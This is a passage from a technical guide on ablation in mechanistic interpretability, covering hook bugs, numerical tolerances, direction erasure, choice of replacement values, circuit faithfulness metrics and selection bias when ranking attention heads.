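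The restoration check can miss a leftover hook. If the leftover hook was already active when the researcher saved the "intact" logits, removing the new hook restores those same altered logits and the check passes. The saved logits should therefore come from a freshly loaded model. In a long-running notebook, reloading the model is often quicker than finding the leftover hook.

PyTorch runs a module's hooks in the order the user attached them, except that a hook with `prepend=True` goes first. Global hooks run before all of these. If a recording hook runs before the ablation hook, it saves the intact value, and the researcher may conclude that the ablation failed. In *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a user of the PyTorch forum ablated heads, recorded attention weights with a second set of hooks and found the weights unchanged. Reordering the hooks could not have changed the weights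 in the ablated layer, because the model computes them before the output that the hook edits, so they should stay the same even when the ablation is correct. The user's code did have a different fault, which was that it took its slices from the attention block's returned output, the same mistake that Huang found.

In-place edits can also corrupt saved data. Many programs save an activation with `detach()`, which separates it from PyTorch's gradient tracking. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, the result shares its storage with the original, so an in-place change to either one appears in both. Suppose a researcher saves a layer's head outputs from the intact run and then loops over the twelve heads, each time setting one head to zero in the saved tensor and inserting the tensor into a new run. The first run is correct, but the saved tensor now lacks head 0. The second run therefore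 lacks heads 0 and 1, and the last lacks all twelve. Heads with higher numbers would then seem to matter more. Editing a fresh `clone()` of the saved tensor each time prevents this.

Text generation reuses stored keys and values. According to Hugging Face's *cache explanation*, this assumes that a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it. Reuse during an ablation is therefore safe only if the hook stays in place from the first token to the last. Users can also freeze the stored keys and values and reuse them for many inputs that begin with the same text, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.cache.key_value_cache module* explains. If the intact model processed that shared text, an ablation affects only the new tokens, and later heads still read intact information from the shared text. Conversely, reusing keys and values from an ablated run corrupts the baseline.

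Counting the hook calls also helps here. With stored keys and values, generating five tokens after the 14-token prompt should trigger the hook five times, first with 14 tokens and then four times with one. The logits at each position should match those from a single ablated pass over the finished text, apart from rounding.

### How close is close enough

Computers round the numbers they store, so two calculations that are mathematically equal can give slightly different results. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) puts the precision of ordinary 32-bit numbers at about seven decimal digits and notes that the order of additions affects the result. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different logits when run alone or in a batch, or on a CPU or a GPU. The intact and ablated runs should use the same machine, batch and padding.

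Under those conditions, several checks should hold to the last bit because they repeat the same operations on the same numbers: the hook that changes nothing, the untouched channels, the values before the edit and the restored logits. Huang reran all three of the study's configurations on a laptop-class CPU, and the result files matched byte for byte apart from the timestamp. On a GPU, some operations add numbers in a varying order, so it makes sense to first run the intact model twice and measure how much the two runs differ.

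Predicting the change in the stream and zeroing the weights both involve different arithmetic from the hooked run, so comparisons with that run need a tolerance. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.utils module* compares activations with a default tolerance of 0.00001. The library's test of ablation effects, which can compare two implementations of a model, allows 0.002. By default, its test of all forward hooks can pass with up to half the comparisons mismatched. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that any particular hook works, and researchers still need to check the one they are using.

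The exact tolerance matters little in 32-bit arithmetic, because a misplaced hook usually produces an error about as large as the head's contribution, thousands of times larger than the rounding error. It matters more in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many large models use. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If one channel of the stream holds 100 and a head adds 0.1, the sum rounds back to 100, so removing the head does not produce the predicted change in that channel. The simplest remedy is to run the checks in 32-bit precision, even if the main experiment does not use it. On recent Nvidia GPUs, TF32 should also be off, because this faster mode keeps only the first 10 bits of each input's fractional part. PyTorch leaves it off by default for matrix multiplication.

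### Removing a direction

Researchers also ablate directions in the residual stream. The idea is that the model may represent a property, such as whether a name has occurred before, by how far the stream extends along some vector $r$. If $r$ has length 1, that distance is the dot product $x \cdot r$, and the ablation subtracts it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

The invariant is that nothing remains along $r$:

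$$x' \cdot r = x \cdot r - (x \cdot r)(r \cdot r) = 0$$

If $x$ = (4, 5, 2, 3) and $r$ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), their dot product is 7, so the ablation subtracts 3.5 from each channel and leaves (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5). The dot product of this result with $r$ is 0, so applying the ablation again should change nothing.

The most common mistake is using a vector $r$ whose length isn't 1. After the ablation, the dot product with $r$ is then $(x \cdot r)(1 - |r|^2)$ instead of zero. With a length of 2, this is −3 times the original dot product, so the code has reversed the component along $r$ and tripled its size instead of removing it. The researcher should also check that the dot product is zero in the residual stream itself, before the next layer normalizes the stream and multiplies each channel by a learned gain, because after those steps it is generally no longer zero.

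The invariant holds only where the hook acts, because every later layer adds to the stream. With $a$ for the output of the next layer's attention and $m$ for that of its MLP, the dot product after that layer is

$$(x' + a + m) \cdot r = a \cdot r + m \cdot r$$

If the two together add (1, 0, 1, 0) in the example, the stream becomes (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5) and its dot product with $r$ is 1. The stream therefore has a component along $r$ again one layer later, even though the ablation was correct.

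This does not necessarily mean that the property has come back, because a layer might add the same amount along $r$ on every prompt, which carries no information about the prompt. The property is back if the amount varies with it, for example if the dot product is higher when a name has occurred before. This can happen in two common ways. An attention head can copy the information from an earlier token if the hook edited only the last one, and an MLP can compute the property from other directions if they hold related information.

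To stop later layers from writing along $r$, the researcher can apply the formula after every addition to the stream. Editing the weights gives the same result. Each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes $W - (Wr)r^\top$, and the embeddings and biases get the same projection. The dot product with $r$ should then be zero after every layer, which is a much stronger invariant. The intervention is also larger, because it removes $r$ from every computation that uses it, including those unrelated to the property.

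### Training a new probe on what remains

Even when $x \cdot r$ is zero in every layer, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Suppose a property is either 1 or −1 and the model writes its value into two channels. Removing the first channel leaves a perfect copy in the second. To find such copies, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations.

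The probe used to check the ablation must be a new one, trained on activations from after the ablation. If the researcher took $r$ from the weight direction of a linear probe, that old probe computes little more than $x \cdot r$. It fails once $x' \cdot r = 0$, whatever else the residual stream contains, so its failure shows only that the component along $r$ is gone.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues remove a property from a model's activations by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the property, then project the activations to remove any component along the classifier's weights. They train another classifier on what is left, project again, and continue in this way. They then run the rest of the model on the projected activations and measure how its behaviour changes. Training the model until a classifier can no longer find the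 property is an alternative, but it produces a different model, and they wanted to explain the original one.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and stopped the rounds when new classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This is the right baseline because, if 80% of the examples have the property, a classifier with 80% accuracy may have learned nothing.

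Each round removes at least one more direction, and with it anything else the model stored there. A more economical approach starts from the average activation of each class. For a property with two values, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be those averages and set

$$r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}$$

The projection formula then makes the two averages equal in a single step. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, also makes the averages equal, for any number of classes, with the smallest possible average change to the activations. They proved that the averages are equal if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that always gives the same prediction. This guarantee covers the data used to compute the averages, and with few examples it may hold only roughly on new prompts.

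*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the three methods in three cases. In two of them, removing random directions hurt the main task more than INLP did, which makes it hard to attribute INLP's effect to the loss of the property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE. The study also gave the ablated model the correct value of the property, which should restore performance if it fell only because that information was missing. In all three cases, models recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP, so part of the damage from INLP probably came from removing other information.

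### What a probe's failure proves

A model may still be using information that a linear probe can't recover at better than chance. *Amnesic Probing* therefore goes too far when it says that the model can't be using the information if a probe does no better than chance. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* says, more carefully, that the method removes at least the information that lets a linear probe do well.

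A property can survive linear erasure in a form that a later MLP can use. Suppose two channels each hold 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property is whether they match. Matching and non-matching pairs both average (0, 0), so logistic regression, a standard linear probe, gives every case a probability of one half. But an MLP in the next layer could compute the property with two neurons. If one outputs the sum of the channels when it is positive and the other outputs minus the sum when that is positive, their total is 2 for a match and 0 otherwise. LEACE would leave these activations unchanged because the two averages are already equal.

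A more flexible probe makes this less likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) studies models trained to forget certain facts. At each layer, the researchers train a new decoder, starting from the model's own, and measure how much of a forgotten answer it can generate from that layer's activations. Earlier work on such models used a linear probe and multiple-choice questions. A decoder that has to produce the answer is a harder test to pass, and researchers can also use it after an ablation. A flexible probe may learn the answers from its training examples, so the test questions must be about other facts.

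A probe can also fail because it is a bad probe. With 768 channels and a few hundred examples, it may fit its training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new prompts. Its failure after the ablation is evidence that the ablation worked only if the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, succeeds on the intact model's activations.

Even a sound probe result applies only to the tokens and layer where the probe was trained. If new probes fail right after the ablation but succeed three layers later, the later layers have recovered the property from other tokens or from a form that the first probes couldn't detect. Training a probe at every later layer shows where this happens.

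The same caution applies to ablating a head. Several heads in GPT-2 small detect that "John" has occurred twice. A researcher can remove one of them, pass all seven checks and still find that a new probe at the end of the sentence detects the repetition. The measured effect then shows what happens without that head's output, but not how the model would behave without the information that "John" was repeated.

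## Choosing what replaces the removed activation

The researcher also has to choose what replaces the removed output. The checks in the previous section don't test this choice. Two correctly implemented ablations of the same head can give very different results, because some replacements remove more than others and some cause additional damage.

### Five replacements

Let $a(x)$ be the component's output on prompt $x$, $\tilde a$ the replacement, and $D$ a reference set of prompts, usually examples of the task under study. There are five common choices:

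| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\tilde a = 0$ | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
| Mean | $\tilde a = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]$ | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Their average |
| Resample | $\tilde a = a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | Whatever is particular to this prompt | Whatever all reference prompts share, plus the particulars of another prompt |
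| Counterfactual | $\tilde a = a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered copy of $x$ | Whatever the alteration changes | Whatever the two prompts share |
| Optimal | $\tilde a = a^*$, the constant that changes the model's predictions least | All information about this prompt | A constant fitted to do little harm |

Each replacement tests something different. Zeroing shows what the model does when the component writes nothing. Mean ablation shows how much the model depends on the component's output varying from prompt to prompt, and resampling shows whether the output from another prompt would work as well. Using the activation from a counterfactual prompt tests the effect of one chosen difference, such as which names appear in the sentence. Optimal ablation estimates how well the model could do if the component carried no information about the prompt.

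Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) call an ablation total if the replacement does not depend on the prompt. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the researcher constructs $\pi(x)$ from $x$, so the replacement may still contain useful information about $x$. Wang and colleagues used a hybrid in their study of indirect object identification (IOI), replacing activations with their average over sentences with three unrelated names. Other researchers add random noise to an activation, which is also partial because some of the original value remains.

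### A head with a constant part

Suppose a head's output is two numbers. The first is always 10. The second is 1 if the correct answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. A later neuron subtracts 6 from the first number, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and adds it to the logits of both names. The second number is added to Mary's logit and subtracted from John's. The logit of "the" is 2 whatever the head's output is.

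The table gives the results for a prompt whose answer is "Mary". The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's and is zero when they are equal.

| Ablation | Head's output | Mary | John | the | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.63 |
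| Mean | (10, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Resample, from another "Mary" prompt | (10, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Resample, from a "John" prompt | (10, −1) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Counterfactual, names swapped | (10, −1) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Optimal | (10.43, 0) | 4.43 | 4.43 | 2 | 0.31 |

Zeroing removes both the constant and the varying part of the output, and the model's top prediction becomes "the". Mean ablation removes only the varying part, so the model still predicts a name but gives the two names equal logits. Both results are correct, because the constant part makes the model predict a name and the varying part determines which one. The logit difference between the two names falls from 2 to 0 in both cases, so a researcher who measured only that would not see that the two ablations have different effects.

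Resampling causes average damage of 0.73, more than twice as much as mean ablation, although both remove the same information. The extra damage arises because half the replacements point to the wrong name. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and they call the loss of the original information deletion. Spoofing can make the model treat one prompt as another, as it does here. It can also conflict with what other components have written, which may put later layers into states that never arose in training.

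The mean may not be a natural value either. In this example, the head never outputs (10, 0). Li and Janson point out that the other activations in a model usually almost determine the value of any one component, so nearly every replacement creates a combination that the model would not produce on its own. This matters if later layers respond to the replacement as if something false were true of the input.

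### Fitting the replacement

Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least damage. With $M(x)$ for the intact model's predictions and $M(x, a)$ for its predictions when the component's output is $a$,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\text{KL}\big(M(x) \,\|\, M(x, a)\big)\right]$$

No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. For an attention head, they fit the constant before the output projection, so that the replacement is limited to directions the head can write in.

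No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss of a random choice is an average of the constants' losses, and an average can't be smaller than the smallest of them. Neither zero nor the best constant carries information about the prompt, so if zeroing does more damage, missing information can't explain the excess. The guarantee covers only the loss in the formula, not other measures such as the logit difference. It also applies only to the prompts used for the fit, and only if gradient descent finds the minimum.

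In their 2024 comparison, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time, on IOI:

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
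| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using a better constant removes about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing. Zero, mean and resample ablation differ much less from one another, by at most a factor of 1.4 in average loss. Zeroing stands out in the last column, which compares how the methods rank the components. Counterfactual ablation comes close to optimal ablation for the median component, but its average loss is eight times as high, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap.

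Li and Janson also applied the idea to factual recall. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model retrieves facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, restores one component's activation to its value without noise, and measures the share of the correct answer's lost probability that this recovers. Li and Janson replaced the noisy embeddings with a constant, which they fitted on 60% of their prompts and tested on the rest. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% with the subject intact, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had evidently left some information about the subject in place.

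The constant produced larger differences between layers than noise did. With the constant, restoring the attention output of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% at that token. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Nobody knows which layers actually matter in GPT-2 XL, so these larger differences don't show that the constant is more accurate.

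The main objection to optimal ablation is that the fitted constant can do more than replace missing information. In the two-number example, the best first number is 10.43 rather than 10 because the increase restores the combined probability of the two names. That repair is small, but in a real model the constant has 64 or more adjustable numbers. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Optimal ablation also takes more computation than the other methods, because the best constants depend on which components the researcher ablates together.

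### For and against zeroing

Zeroing an activation needs no reference prompts or fitting, and it is the same intervention for every task. It is equivalent to deleting the component, so it is the right test if someone plans to delete a head without replacing it.

Zeroing can also detect contributions that mean ablation misses. If a head writes the same useful vector on every prompt, mean ablation replaces its output with that same vector, so the head seems unimportant. And if whole components were randomly switched off during training, the model would already have encountered zero as the output of a missing component. Li and Janson consider training models this way but note that it encourages them to spread the same work over many components, which makes them harder to analyse.

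The strongest argument against zeroing is that the zero point is arbitrary. In a model with biases, such as GPT-2, one can add a constant vector $c$ to a head's output and subtract $cW_O^h$ from the output bias:

$$(r^h + c)\,W_O^h + (b_O - c\,W_O^h) = r^h W_O^h + b_O$$

The two models give identical outputs on every prompt, but zeroing the head removes $r^h W_O^h$ from one and $(r^h + c)W_O^h$ from the other. In the earlier example, the constant 10 could be in the output bias instead of the head, and zeroing would then have the same effect as mean ablation. The other four replacements shift with the head's output, so their results don't depend on where the constant is stored. Zeroing a large constant also rescales the rest of the residual stream through the normalization.

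In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found that zeroing worked less well than mean ablation for pruning GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms. They tested each component by ablation before deleting it. With mean ablation, they produced a model that was 33% smaller, kept only two attention heads and all the MLPs, and still got every validation example right. With zeroing, they could remove only about 20% before accuracy fell sharply, and results varied more between runs. They attribute this to zeroing one component disturbing the later ones, which makes more components seem necessary.

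### The reference prompts

Mean ablation avoids setting the activation to an arbitrary value of zero, but its result depends on the reference set. If every reference sentence has a repeated name, the average output of a head that detects repetition still carries the signal that a name has occurred twice. Adding sentences without repetition would weaken that signal and probably increase the measured effect of the ablation.

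Researchers often compute a separate average for each token position, because a head may behave differently at the second token and the tenth. But if only one prompt in the set has 20 tokens, the average at position 20 is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing there. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also don't ablate the padding token at the start of each prompt, even when zeroing, because its activations are the same on every prompt and attention heads often attend to it when nothing else is relevant.

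Resampling and counterfactuals need prompts that line up token by token. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" differ by one word, but from that word on, each activation from one sentence goes into the position of a different word in the other. This misalignment can do damage unrelated to the meaning of "not". Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a task about years, where all prompts followed one template, and much more on IOI, where the templates differ.

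Closely matched counterfactuals have the opposite problem, because they leave everything the two prompts share unchanged. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example in which a model completing Python code has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so replacing activations with those from the paired prompt never tests the part of the circuit that copies the name to the last token. Mean ablation does test it, because the names vary across pairs.

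The same paper defends mean ablation against the objection that it produces unnatural states. It argues that if a circuit still works when every activation outside it is replaced by its mean, unnatural values are unlikely to be the reason, because they should hurt performance much more often than they help. This is reasonable for tests that keep the circuit and ablate the rest. The argument does not apply when the researcher ablates the component of interest and treats the damage as evidence that the component matters, because any damage from unnatural values then counts in favor of the researcher's hypothesis.

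### When the sign changes: a feature in Gemma-2-2B

An experiment from May 2026 shows how much can depend on the replacement. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable. One of this autoencoder's features, number 15,289, seemed to respond to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The experimenter then ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts in which a token recurred, and measured how much the feature's activity changed:

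| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | −57% | +7% |
| 12.0 | −19% | +4% |
| 12.6 | −12% | +1% |
| 12.2 | About 0% | +14% |

Zeroing head 12.3 makes it look like the main source of the feature, but mean-ablating it slightly strengthens the feature, and mean-ablating any other head doesn't reduce the feature either. But ablating head 12.6 reduced a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods.

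The experimenter concluded that the apparent circuit came from the unnatural zero, which may be right. But all 2,000 prompts contained a repetition, and the reference average came from the same prompts. If head 12.3 writes much the same vector whenever a token recurs, the average would preserve part of that signal, which could also explain the result. Averaging over prompts without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. The experimenter also tested only one model, one layer and one autoencoder size, and did not try resampling or natural text.

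The published hook also can't have produced the mean-ablation column. It is a forward hook on the attention block, and its line `output[:, :, head_idx, :] = mean_output[head_idx]` indexes four axes, the third for the head. In TransformerLens, whose naming the code follows, the block's output has only three axes and none for the head, so the line would raise an error. It would also fail in the Hugging Face version of the model, where the block returns a tuple. The code that produced the column may be correct, but anyone relying on the result should first check that it edits the head's output before the projection, for example at `hook_z`.

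### How the choice changes circuit scores

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to get their faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other settings. Resampling from the same kind of reference sentences gave systematically lower scores than averaging over them. The score also rose steadily as the average included more sentences. This fits the account of spoofing, since an average over many sentences contains little of any particular one.

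The replacement was one of several choices that mattered. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections between components instead of whole components, the score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity in circuits for copying. Keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, rather than only the selected ones, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

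Another case from Miller and colleagues shows spoofing clearly. Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, had to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they used resampling instead, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a player of another sport.

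Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single true circuit until the researcher has chosen an ablation, so these differences don't show that some methods measure it better than others. They studied tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a model's weights, so the correct explanation is known in advance. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". It has a connection that is useful only because it carries each token's position. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because the third token is third in every prompt.

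An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and found that they missed parts of the reference circuit. The algorithms used resampling, but the reference circuit was based on zeroing activations. Miller and colleagues revised the reference circuit to fit resampling, adapted two of the algorithms to score connections, and found that all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

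Li and Janson's results are a reason to consider optimal ablation, which replaces removed activations with fitted constants. They searched for IOI circuits that kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. With optimal ablation, the best circuit had 32% lower loss than with counterfactuals, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand also came closer to the best possible for their size under optimal ablation than under the other methods. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, which is fair if those circuits are right. But fitting the constants can also let the excluded parts of the model lower the loss, so a lower loss does not prove that the circuit explains more.

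Later studies show that the choice sometimes matters little. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons. They had already selected the circuits by other means, so the correlations show only that removing the same large set of components has similar effects under both methods, not that both would pick out the same components. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to give answers one higher than the correct sum. Zero, mean and prompt-specific ablation of the same heads each eliminated the off-by-one answers and restored ordinary addition in every case.

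Rankings of single heads are less robust to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit, which contribute little until other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeroing, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values matched to the head's usual mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. For identifying backup heads, testing heads together mattered more than the choice of replacement.

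Zeroing can also make a set of heads look more important than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one selection of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did very well on several languages when the researchers zeroed all the others. But zeroing the selected heads did much less damage than zeroing the heads in the proposed circuit. The high score may have come from redundancy, or from removing other heads that were interfering.

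### Matching the replacement to the claim

Miller and colleagues put the choice for IOI simply. Zeroing suits a circuit that is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation suits one that only chooses between the names. The same reasoning extends to other claims:

| Claim | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| The model can run without this component | Zero |
| The task depends on how the component's output varies between prompts | Mean over prompts for that task |
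| The component carries one particular fact, such as which name came first | Counterfactual prompts that differ only in that fact |
| The component's exact output is irrelevant to the task | Resample |
| Losing the component's information does at least this much damage | Optimal |

A researcher who can afford it should run more than one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this as a routine check, keeping its selected heads fixed and measuring how their effect depends on the replacement. When the results differ, the pattern helps to explain why:

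- If zeroing does much more damage than mean ablation, the model depends on the component's constant output, or zero itself is disrupting later layers. Moving the output gradually from the mean towards zero can help, since a sudden jump in damage would suggest a threshold somewhere downstream.
- If resampling does much more damage than mean ablation, the replacement is probably supplying wrong information. The model's errors should then match the prompt that the replacement came from, as they did with the athletes.
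- If mean ablation does much more damage than optimal ablation, most of its effect comes from the particular constant and not from the missing information. The component may still matter, but the mean-ablation figure overstates how much.
- If a counterfactual has little effect and mean ablation has a large one, the component probably handles something that both prompts in each pair share.

If ablating a component has a large effect with every replacement method, the effect is unlikely to come from a poor choice of replacement. The component may still matter in the intact model even if ablating it has almost no effect with any method, because later heads can compensate whichever value replaces the activation.

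## Measuring the effect and comparing it with chance

GPT-2 small returns about 50,000 logits for each position in the text, and an ablation changes them slightly. The researcher has to reduce this change to one number, and some ways of doing so hide real damage. The number is also hard to interpret alone, because ablating almost any head changes the output a little. The researcher needs to compare it with the effect of ablating other heads.

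### Accuracy at 0% and near 100%

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest logit, so an ablation can change it only by moving the correct token into or out of first place. Huang tested GPT-2 small on copying and on sums such as "Q: 7+12=", with both numbers between 1 and 20. The model got none of 200 sums right, and no ablation can lower an accuracy of zero. Unchanged accuracy on the sums is therefore not evidence that the heads used for copying have no effect on arithmetic.

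Copying accuracy was 99.5%. Severe damage would lower this, but the probability of the correct answer can fall a lot before accuracy does. Huang therefore also measured the log-probability of the correct answer. On copying it averaged −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. A drop of 0.4 nats would reduce that to 29%, but the model would still get the prompt right if every other word were below 29%. On arithmetic the average was −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%, and it could still fall much further.

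A threshold can also exaggerate effects. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the correct answer's logit. If that answer leads the runner-up by 0.5, ablating any one head makes the model wrong, so each head looks decisive. If it leads by 1.5, the model stays correct after any single ablation, and none of the heads seems to matter. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends continuous metrics for finding important components and accepts accuracy mainly for confirming a finished hypothesis.

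Log-probability also barely changes when the model is almost certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. Its log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats, while its logit rises by 9.22. An ablation that reversed this change would look harmless if measured by log-probability. Huang's copying task avoids the problem because the typical probability is far below 99%.

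### Logit difference, log-probability and KL divergence

The three common continuous metrics respond to different changes. In the example below, the correct answer is "Mary", the wrong name is "John", and the only other token is "the". KL divergence measures the change in all three probabilities.

| What the ablation does | Logits of Mary, John, the | Logit difference | Log-probability of Mary | KL divergence |
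|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 3, 2 | 2 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Lowers Mary by 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 2 | 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lowers both names by 2.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 2 | 2 | −0.55 | 0.28 |
| Swaps John and "the" | 5, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Raises Mary by 1 | 6, 3, 2 | 3 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Halves every logit | 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.12 |

"Mary" has the highest logit in every row, so accuracy would register none of these changes.

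The logit difference doesn't change when an ablation lowers both names' logits equally, so it measures only how strongly the model favors one name over the other. Log-probability falls by similar amounts in the second and third rows, so it can't distinguish them. KL divergence registers every change, but it is never negative, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, so it doesn't distinguish an ablation that helps the model, as in the fifth row, from one that harms it.

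The logit difference is misleading in the last row. Halving every logit makes the model less certain about everything, but it also shrinks the gap between the names, as if the ablation had removed information about them. In the fourth row, the logit difference misleads in the opposite direction, because the gap grows although "Mary" is no more probable than before. Checking the two names' logits or log-probabilities separately reveals both problems. All these metrics come from the same forward pass, so recording them all adds almost no computation.

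Researchers often used to measure effects by the plain probability of the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that this could miss heads that work against the correct answer. In the IOI task, two "negative name-mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the correct name's logit. Zhang and Nanda used denoising, restoring one head's output at a time in a corrupted run. Restoring a negative head should lower the correct name's probability further, but the corruption had already reduced that probability to 0.03 on average, so no head could lower the average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or lower. Head 11.10's effect was −0.022, so they would have missed it using probability alone. They detected both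 heads using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, which suits IOI because the wrong name is an obvious alternative to the right one. Huang's task of copying four unrelated words has no single obvious wrong answer, so log-probability was a reasonable choice.

### Choosing the heads on one half and testing them on the other

Huang generated 200 copying prompts and, before measuring any head, split them into a discovery half and a held-out half of 100 each. The effect of head $h$ on either half is the average drop in the correct word's log-probability when that head alone is zeroed:

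$$\Delta_h = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_{-h}(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ its correct next word and $p_{-h}$ the probability with head $h$ ablated. Huang computed this effect for all 144 heads on the discovery half and took the five with the largest effects as candidates. Huang used the held-out half only to measure the size of the candidates' effects.

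Without this split, the effects would probably look too large. A measured effect is the head's true average effect plus an error that depends on which prompts were sampled. Heads with a positive error are more likely to reach the top five, so the selected heads' errors are positive on average. If all 144 heads had no effect and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest measured effect would still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. On new prompts, the same head's expected measured effect would be zero.

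Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking the best of several candidates and calculating an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it from the same data. When there were no real effects, the interval contained the true value in less than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. With a strong signal, it contained the true value in 88.8%, because the true best candidate nearly always won and luck had little influence on the choice. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 50 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 86%, and their scores on 200 test cases are independent. The expected score of the best one is 91.2%.

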